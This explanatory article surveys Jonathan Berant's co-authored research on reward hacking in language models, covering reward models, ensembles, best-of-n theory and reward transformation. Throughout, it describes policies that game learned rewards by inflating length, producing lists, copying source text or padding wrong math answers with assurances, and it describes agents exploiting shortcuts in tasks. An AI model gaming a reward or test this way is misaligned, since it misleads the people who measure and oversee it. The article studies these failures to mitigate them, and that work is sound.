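# Jonathan Berant on the limits of technical fixes for reward hacking

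## What is reward hacking, and what has Berant published on it?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score by exploiting errors in the score, without improving at what its designers wanted the score to measure. In language models, the score often comes from a second model, the reward model, which rates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers fit the reward model to human judgments, then train or steer the language model, called the policy, towards responses that score well. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the policy can end up producing more of it.

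Jonathan Berant, a professor of natural language processing at Tel Aviv University who has also worked at Google DeepMind, has co-written several papers on this problem since 2023. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), the best known of these, found that ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

### From comparisons to a score

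A reward model usually starts from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To turn thousands of such marks into a scale, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward of each response, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 they would choose A about 95% of the time, and with no gap, 50%. The reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

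The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine a zero point, which may differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 2 means little without the rewards that other responses to the same prompt would get.

Reward models also match human preferences only loosely, even on data similar to their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of up to 3 billion parameters on a public set of dialogue preferences, and the largest agreed with the raters on about 69% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreements are presumably close calls on which two raters would differ, but others are errors that a policy can exploit.

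### Steering the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward as a training signal. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy, which is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. Training maximises

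average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies match, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

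In theory, this objective can be solved exactly by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores one unit above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns small differences in reward into very large differences in behaviour, whether or not the reward model had those differences right. RLHF is now one of several stages in preparing a model for use, according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, but the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy is still the standard way to frame the problem.

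Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The system samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This too is a departure from the reference policy, since the responses that reach the user no longer follow its distribution. To compare best-of-n with RLHF at equal distance, researchers need its KL divergence, and for years many papers gave it as

log n − (n − 1)/n

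For n = 64, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the difference is about 3.17 nats. The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by reward and replacing each with its percentile, a number between 0 and 1. A sample from the reference policy is then a uniform random number u, and best-of-n returns the largest of n such numbers, which has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

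The argument treats percentiles as continuous, which goes wrong when a single response is likely enough to come up more than once. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Berant co-wrote, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and does not equal it in general. In the paper's counterexample, the reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward favours 1. Best-of-64 then returns 1 almost every time. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 and grows without limit as n rises.

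How much the old formula overshoots depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no single response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and responses no likelier than one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula is nearly right for long open-ended answers. On a yes-or-no question, it can badly overstate the divergence. For such cases they offer an estimator that uses the probability of the response returned. They conjecture that on average the estimator never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they have no proof.

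They also showed that the win rate of a best-of-n response against a fresh sample from the reference policy is at most n/(n + 1), or 98.5% for n = 64. A response wins if it has the higher reward. If the reward doesn't accurately measure what makes answers good, a policy can come close to this bound and stay within a few nats of the reference policy without its answers getting any better in human judgment.

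### How the search finds the errors

Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of what a wrong reward does. In their dialogue data, where raters had picked the more helpful of two replies, about 8% of the replies were lists. The share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected replies, so the raters showed no general preference for lists. The team then used RLHF to train a policy against each of five reward models fitted to this data. Under three of the five, the share of lists in the policy's output rose to about 50%, and pooling the five scores did not prevent the increase.

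The count shows a large shift towards a feature that the raters had not favoured, but it does not prove that any particular list was a bad answer. To test for lost quality, the authors scored their policies with a larger reward model that was not used in the RLHF. In some runs, its scores fell even as the RLHF objective kept improving. This stage, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimization. Researchers often use the term interchangeably with reward hacking, but it helps to reserve "hacking" for the exploitation of an error. The larger model is also only a proxy for true quality. It was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones and may share some of their mistakes.

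A policy ends up favouring responses whose rewards are too high partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose each reward is true quality plus an error, and 64 sampled responses are all equally good. The response with the highest reward is then the one with the largest error in its favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, that error will average about 2.3 standard deviations. Picking the highest reward therefore selects for errors even if no one is looking for them. When the responses differ in quality, the winner is usually somewhat better and somewhat overrated, and we can't tell from the reward alone how much of its lead comes from each.

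Reward hacking also arises because the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while optimization keeps changing what the policy writes. Eventually the reward model must score text unlike anything the raters saw, where no rater has corrected its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic", and it does not require reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the work by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference, found that best-of-n alone promotes responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree. RLHF usually moves the policy much further from the reference policy, and it was in the RLHF runs that the outside scores visibly fell.

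The KL penalty slows this process without correcting the reward model. It keeps the policy near the reference policy, which helps only if the reward model is accurate there, and the reward model has usually been trained on raters' comparisons of responses from some other model. In the dialogue data, a 52-billion-parameter model had written the replies, whereas the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A heavier penalty also blocks good changes along with bad ones. KL may not be the right distance to penalise, either. A talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, presents a different penalty that did better in realistic tests, including RLHF.

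More recent systems still hack their rewards. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks for AI agents, and judges classed the agent's final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. Those agents exploited flawed tasks, a wider problem than errors in a learned reward model. *HARVE* (2026) is closer to Berant's subject. It uses 1,203 pairs of answers to test whether a reward model prefers a doctored answer to a sound one of the same length and structure. The doctored answer might cite a fake authority or answer a slightly different question.

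### Berant's part in the work

Berant began working on rewards only after a career in computational linguistics. Hutchinson (2022) reports in *Giant Shift Forward*, a profile for the Azrieli Foundation, that he began his doctorate at Tel Aviv in 2007 and studied whether a computer can tell that one statement follows from another. He then held postdoctoral posts at Stanford and Google, and is now an associate professor at Tel Aviv's Blavatnik School of Computer Science. In August 2026 his homepage still listed him as on leave at Google in Seattle and taking no new students until summer 2026, but that notice may be out of date.

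Besides the papers on ensembles and best-of-n, two others propose fixes. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reshape the reward so that further gains on an already good response count for less. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy to match the reward differences of an explicit reward model or a family of them.

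| Paper | Subject | Preprint | Publication | Berant's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensembles | December 2023 | Conference on Language Modeling, 2024 | Last of 12 authors, core contributor |
| Beirami and colleagues | Best-of-n theory | January 2024 | ICML 2025 | Third of 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Transformation | February 2024 | ICML 2024 | Third of 7 |
| Fisch and colleagues | Distillation | May 2024 | Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025 | Last of 8, core contributor |

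He was also second of ten authors on the NeurIPS version of the ensemble work. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists two papers on related questions. He is eighth of nine authors on *Rewarding Progress* (October 2024), which is about automated verifiers for a model's reasoning, and third of twelve on *InfAlign* (December 2024), which is about training a policy with its use at inference in mind.

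In computer science, the last author listed is often a senior researcher who guided the project. "Core contributor" is the papers' own label, and on the ensemble paper it applies to four of the twelve authors. It is therefore fair to say that Berant had a leading part in the ensemble and distillation work. It would be a stretch to say the same of the transformation paper, which marks no special role for Berant and whose first author did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. None of the papers identifies which author held which opinion or wrote which sentence, so "mitigate but do not eliminate" is the joint wording of twelve people about the ensembles they tested.

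Berant does not appear to have set out his own view on reward hacking in a talk, interview or essay. The closest thing is a remark he made to Hutchinson in 2022, before any of these papers. Commenting on a program that fooled some judges in a 2014 Turing test by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, he said that trying to solve the test "doesn't lead to intelligence, but leads to deceit". Hutchinson extends the point to benchmarks in general, which programs learn to pass with strategies specific to the test, and reports that Berant wanted to work on this "evaluation crisis" next. This resembles reward hacking because in both cases optimization raises a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. But Berant was talking about how researchers measure progress, and he did not discuss reward models there or whether better ones could solve the problem.

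## How far do ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, and where do they fail?

If two reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will often get a low score from the other. An ensemble combines the scores, so one model's error counts for less. How much this helps depends on how different the mistakes are. Eisenstein and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this, using small language models from 2023.

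They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The pretrainings at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the model's initial weights and its sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for Reddit and dialogue learned from human comparisons, while those for news learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

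The team evaluated the policies with two larger models. One was a T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. The other was PaLM 2, which the team prompted to choose between the trained policy's response and the reference policy's. PaLM 2 had not been trained on the preference data, and the team showed it each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the first position.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

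The 25 reward models of each size performed almost equally well on familiar data. Those with 3 billion parameters agreed with human raters on an average of 71.4% of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed more when picking the best of 16 newly generated summaries. Two models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary only 40% of the time, and two from the same run did so 57% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. For dialogue, the figures were 44% and 55%.

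This is underspecification, meaning the training data are consistent with many models that score alike on familiar data but differ on new data. Here the pretraining seed, which developers rarely think about when they build a reward model, strongly influenced which answers ranked highest.

Models with the same pretraining also tend to make the same mistakes. When the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they scored their own picks 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. The models with the same pretraining thus repeated about half of the apparent overestimate of 0.53.

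The reward models disagreed more about how to rank summaries as RLHF progressed, particularly under a weak KL penalty, and models from different pretraining runs agreed least. The team measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and comparing the models' rankings.

### Outvoting an error

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. In a finetune ensemble, the members share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Pretrain ensembles are more varied but take much more compute, because pretraining has to be run five times.

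The five rewards then have to become one. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a sound answer gets rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, while an off-topic answer gets −0.5, −0.2, 3.5, −0.4 and −0.4. The third model badly overrates the off-topic answer and would choose it if used alone. Each of the four rules that the team tried would choose the sound one:

| Rule | Sound answer | Off-topic answer |
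|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −1.15 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | −0.5 |

If the third model's reward for the off-topic answer were 7.0, the mean would rise to 1.1 and the off-topic answer would win. The other rules would still reject it, but no rule could help if all five models overrated it.

The median and minimum make sense only if the ensemble members share a zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. During fine-tuning, the team therefore added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

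In the experiments, the rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The choice of members mattered more. With best-of-64, the largest reward models and the larger T5 as judge, Reddit summaries chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. For dialogue with best-of-32, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The ensembles also did better than single models when PaLM 2 was the judge, although the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

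The benefit and its limits are easier to see in RLHF. The table shows the average reward from the larger T5 for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, at two values of the KL penalty's weight, β. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
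| Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty, which allows harder optimization, made the single model's policy much worse. The pretrain ensemble's policy also got worse, but by far less. With larger reward models, pretrain ensembles showed no such decline by this measure. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved away from the reference policy. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can evidently miss some of the damage.

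### The five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five large shifts in what the policies wrote after RLHF, away from both the reference policy's output and the preference data. A pretrain ensemble prevented none of them.

Lists rose to about half of the dialogue policy's output. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post, with the team's measure of overlap also doubling. News summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

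The hacks seem to have different origins. Raters showed no preference for lists, but they slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and copying, and RLHF amplified these real but weak preferences far beyond anything in the data. The news hacks probably involve little error in the reward models, since a short, vague summary does contradict its source less often. The reward measured only factual consistency, so a policy could score well by saying less. Ensembles made little difference to the measured reward on this task, and the team guessed that every model led to the same simple strategy.

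No human raters judged the outputs, and some of the longer summaries may have been better. But the reward for a summary twice the usual length is based on very few human comparisons, and the ensemble did not indicate this.

Eisenstein and colleagues are more cautious in the full paper than in the earlier NeurIPS version, where they ended the abstract by saying that a simple ensemble "can help to address this issue".

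### Why the members agree on a mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but it is less reliable far from that data. Suppose the training summaries run from 100 to 150 characters and the longer ones are preferred slightly more often. All five reward models may learn that longer is better, with no data to show where that stops being true. They will then all give a 300-character summary a very high score. Eisenstein and colleagues give this kind of explanation for the hacks that survive ensembling: optimization moves the policy toward outputs on which all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

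They suspect that other common uncertainty estimates, such as Monte Carlo dropout, have the same fault, but they did not test this. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single model many times with random parts switched off and treats the spread of the results as the model's uncertainty. They suggest that future work use estimates that account for distance from the preference data, such as Gaussian processes, whose error bars usually widen where data are scarce.

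Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem of shared errors into mathematics. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

With five models and independent errors, the variance falls to a fifth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In best-of-n with 64 equally good responses, five independent models would reduce the average overestimate of the winner from 2.3σ to about 1.0σ, but five with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to 1.8σ.

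They also proved that the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model gives an answer a reward of 3, the answer may deserve 3, or it may deserve 1 and every model may overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

In their small test on real models, an ensemble of five reward models chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 grade-school math problems. It picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did and overstated the quality of its picks less. No weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average of the scores. The model writing the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so there was little room for a larger gain.

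### A more hopeful experiment

Two months before the preprint on pretrain ensembles, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. The team used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label pairs of responses, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They then used the gold model to score the policies optimized against the smaller models.

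They compared the mean with two more cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Under the cautious rules, the gold score did not fall even at best-of-12,500. Using the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

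More varied members cannot explain the better result, because the five reward models had the same pretraining. That makes them a finetune ensemble, the weaker kind in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The labels are a likelier reason. Randomly flipped labels have no consistent direction, so the errors they cause may differ between members and a cautious rule can catch them, whereas human raters can all lean the same way. The gold model also defined what counted as quality. If it overvalued long answers, a policy that wrote ever longer ones would have appeared to improve, and nobody would have recorded a hack.

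The teams also measured differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score over a fixed number of training steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty. The latter point out that a policy still in training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the reference policy. Neither team repeated the other's experiment with only the labels changed, so it is uncertain how much each difference contributed.

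### Cheaper ensembles and other uses of disagreement

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four reward models took about four times as long to run as a single model. Their alternative is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several interchangeable blocks, called experts. They trained eight experts per layer and then averaged the experts' weights to produce one ordinary reward model, which runs as fast as any other of its size.

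For a policy with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally led to higher scores from a larger judge than three kinds of four-model ensemble did. It also did better than WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of whole reward models. The best version's policy only narrowly beat the mean ensemble's, winning 22.0% of comparisons, losing 17.6% and tying the rest. Fu and Xue say that merging "largely mitigates reward hacking, though minor residual effects remain". All the experts start as copies of the same weights and learn from the same preferences, so there is little reason to expect merging to remove their shared errors.

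Disagreement between judges can also be used to choose which responses to train on. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used pairs of large language models to score a policy's medical answers against a written list of criteria. Training on each judge alone gave test scores of 0.296 and 0.338, and training on their average gave 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. A different pair of judges, weighted by confidence and filtered in the same way, reached 0.364.

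The filter was sensitive to its threshold. On a smaller test set, a version that dropped only 2% of answers did worse than no filter. Liu and colleagues also note that their method does not eliminate biases shared across judges, so an answer that both judges overrate passes the filter.

Other researchers try to make a single reward model estimate its own uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents such a model and subtracts the model's uncertainty from the reward during RLHF. The policy kept improving for longer than with a standard reward model, but its performance eventually degraded.

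Distance from the training data may not be a simple guide either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that an ensemble was most uncertain about the policies whose responses lay closest to the reward model's training data. Ensemble disagreement therefore differs from distance, which is a premise of the call for distance-aware estimates. But the study measured distance from a single average point, which is a crude way to summarize a varied dataset.

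### Would more varied members help?

Even the members of the pretrain ensembles shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of labels. The experiment therefore does not show whether a more varied ensemble would have caught the five hacks.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, by having them score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. This extends the earlier finding about pretraining seeds to model families, and it suggests that mixing families might make some errors cancel.

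Other errors are shared by models from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better response in each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 judges with independent errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

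These two studies tested judges on fixed sets of answers, with no policy that could learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained such a policy on grade-school math problems, with a reward based on how confidently language models answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. A single evaluator worked well at first, but with much longer training the policy learned to pad wrong solutions with empty assurances, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

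They then averaged the rewards of four evaluators from different families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed, as the policy found patterns that most of the evaluators rewarded. The test was demanding because the training objective had no KL penalty and one of the four evaluators was the policy itself. The evaluators were also general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human preferences.

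Outside information helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, the collapse did not occur and accuracy slipped only slightly. But this method requires tasks with correct answers, like math problems, and the dialogue and Reddit tasks have none.

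## What do transforming and distilling rewards repair, and what do they leave?

Developers who have no correct answers to check against can still change how a policy uses the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues reshape the scores before RLHF. Fisch and colleagues skip reinforcement learning and train the policy to copy the reward model's preferences directly.

### Rewarding the chance of a good answer

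RLHF weights every unit of reward equally. If a reward model gives one unit for turning a bad answer into a passable one and one unit for polishing an excellent answer, both improvements count the same in training. Wang and colleagues started from a definition of what training should achieve and derived a transformation that makes polishing count for less.

They want the policy to behave as the reference policy would if it wrote only good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should then be proportional to

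π_ref(response) × P(good)^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the probability under the reference policy, P(good) is the chance that the response is good, and β sets how strongly goodness counts. The exact solution to the RLHF objective has a similar form, π_ref(response) × e^(u/β), where u is the reward the policy maximises. The two expressions agree if u = log P(good).

That leaves the meaning of "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if raters would prefer it to some chosen reference answer with reward r_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), so the transformed reward is

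u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards, which would otherwise distort the result.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 99.9% chance. The gap in raw reward is log 999 − log 99, or about 2.31. With β = 1, RLHF therefore multiplies the better answer's relative probability by e^2.31, which is about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors become about 11 billion and 1.09. A learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers, so most of the increase under the raw reward would be a response to noise.

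The slope of u shows where the policy can still gain. It is about 0.95 three units below the reference answer, 0.5 at the reference answer, and 0.05 three units above it.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy against T5 reward models with 220 million parameters, using dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference answer was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses to the prompt.

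The transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the reference policy, according to both PaLM 2 and a larger T5. It also produced fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. The transformation substantially reduced two shortcuts that policies trained on the raw reward drifted towards: lists, and advice to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

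### A wrong ranking survives

The transformed reward always rises when the raw reward rises, so the ranking of responses to a prompt stays the same. Best-of-n with a single reward model therefore returns the same response before and after the transformation. In RLHF, a policy still favours a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first, though often less strongly.

The size of the reduction depends on where the responses lie relative to the reference answer. In this invented example, a reward model wrongly prefers a list to a better plain answer, and β = 1.

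| Estimated chance of beating the reference answer (list, plain) | Push towards the list, raw reward | Push towards the list, transformed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 99% | 10 times | 1.01 times |
| 90%, 60% | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10%, 1% | 11 times | 10 times |

The transformation barely weakens the error when both answers score well below the reference answer. Most responses will score that low if the reference value is set too high. If it is set too low, the reward flattens before the policy has improved much. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference value for every prompt, the policy did worse than with the raw reward. They advise choosing a value that the policy can reach and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Choosing that value requires some idea of where the reward model stops being reliable.

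An outside test was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with several versions of the reward. With both the log-sigmoid version and the raw reward, the measured reward kept rising while the win rate against the starting model fell. The fall was much smaller with the log-sigmoid version. After one pass through the data, its policy was slightly worse than the starting model, with a length-adjusted win rate of 47.6%, compared with 0.1% for the policy trained on the raw reward.

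A plain sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), did best, at 70.8%. It stays between 0 and 1, while the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from steadier training, because very large rewards are hard to learn for the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The plain sigmoid also leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged, so its advantage can't come from correcting that ranking.

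### Two goals at once

The transformation does change rankings when developers add up several rewards. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. Answer B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards, measured from the reference answers, have the same sum, so RLHF on the raw rewards treats A and B alike. The transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good on both counts. That chance is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B, so with β = 1, training favours A by a factor of 1.8.

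This reading of the sum assumes that whether a response is judged helpful is independent of whether it is judged harmless. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding transformed rewards worked better than a weighted sum of raw rewards in both best-of-n and RLHF. The raw sum had made hacking worse because the policy earned very high harmlessness rewards, then exploited the helpfulness model more to make up for the helpfulness reward it had lost.

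Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign*, another paper that Berant co-wrote, that the method also heavily penalises weakness on any single reward. If one reward model wrongly gives a sound answer a very low score, high scores from the others can do little to offset it.

### Ranks and ties

*InfAlign* replaces the reward with a rank, called the "calibrated reward", which is the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response beats. Balashankar and colleagues estimated it from 100 samples per prompt. A response that the reward model wildly overrates can therefore score no higher than 1. Developers then transform the rank to suit how they will use the policy. For best-of-4, the team found that e^(10c) works well, where c is the calibrated reward. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this transformation gives the most weight to gains near the top. Moving from the 90th to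 the 100th percentile adds about 55 times as much to the reward as moving from the 50th to the 60th. The method improved win rates by 3–8% over earlier ones when both policies used best-of-n or faced an attacker who picks the worst of n responses.

They also report that calibration reduces reward hacking, but they show this only for reward models, not for trained policies. They planted a phrase, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, at the start of the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had the phrase. Calibrated models were more accurate. This is puzzling, because they also prove that exact calibration preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so it shouldn't change which response scores higher. The gain presumably comes from how they trained the calibrated models or estimated the calibrated rewards.

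*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats small differences in reward as noise. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the popular reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

Their method scores each response four times using Monte Carlo dropout and uses the spread to estimate the noise. It then groups responses whose rewards probably differ by less than a set threshold and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. This can turn a wrong ranking into a tie, which the log-sigmoid can't do. Sock and Farah would probably tie. Djokovic would still rank above Farah, since they are 18 points apart and the threshold for this reward model was 10.

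To test the effect on training, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model from data in which 80% of pairs favoured following instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the model's raw rewards increasingly hedged and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the rewards reduced both problems.

They also tried four existing reward models on three benchmarks, at two strengths of the KL penalty. Grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and did no clear harm in the rest. In two cases, both on maths problems, training on grouped rewards still produced policies that answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw rewards. Sometimes accuracy still fell with grouping, but by less. With the reward model GRM and a weak KL penalty, accuracy on a set of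 maths problems fell from the starting model's 47.2% to 45.9% with grouped rewards and 39.5% with raw ones. All the policies were trained from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping them did not improve results. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that dropout misses errors far from the training data. Grouping would not remove such an error if the margin was wide and the scores varied little.

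### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which ties each response's probability to its reward. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward gap between two responses to a prompt from their probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

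Here π is the probability under the policy. Every policy thus has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference policy. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Most pairs, however, have only one label. If A won its only comparison with B, the best fit to the data makes A certain to win, which requires an infinite reward gap. The loss for the pair is −log σ(gap), which is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Fisch and colleagues proved that if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, every optimal solution gives the rejected responses zero probability. The parameter β can slow this but can't prevent it.

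The preferred responses need not become more likely either. Suppose the reference policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 10%, and training cuts the preferred response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.000001%. With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.00001, which is nearly perfect, but the policy now almost never writes the preferred response. The remaining 99.9% of the probability is on other responses, which raters may never have seen.

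To see where the probability might go, Fisch and colleagues analysed a very simple policy that ignores word order. DPO training shifted probability from the preferred response towards text that just repeats the word that most distinguishes that response from the rejected one.

### Copying a reward model

Fisch and colleagues avoid the infinite gaps by giving the policy a finite target. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences. For each pair of responses, the loss is

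[(r(A) − r(B)) − β × (log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))]²

If the reward model scores A two units higher than B, the loss is zero when the implicit gap is exactly two and rises if the gap grows further. The pairs need no human labels, so developers can use as many as they like. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, since it isn't needed once training ends.

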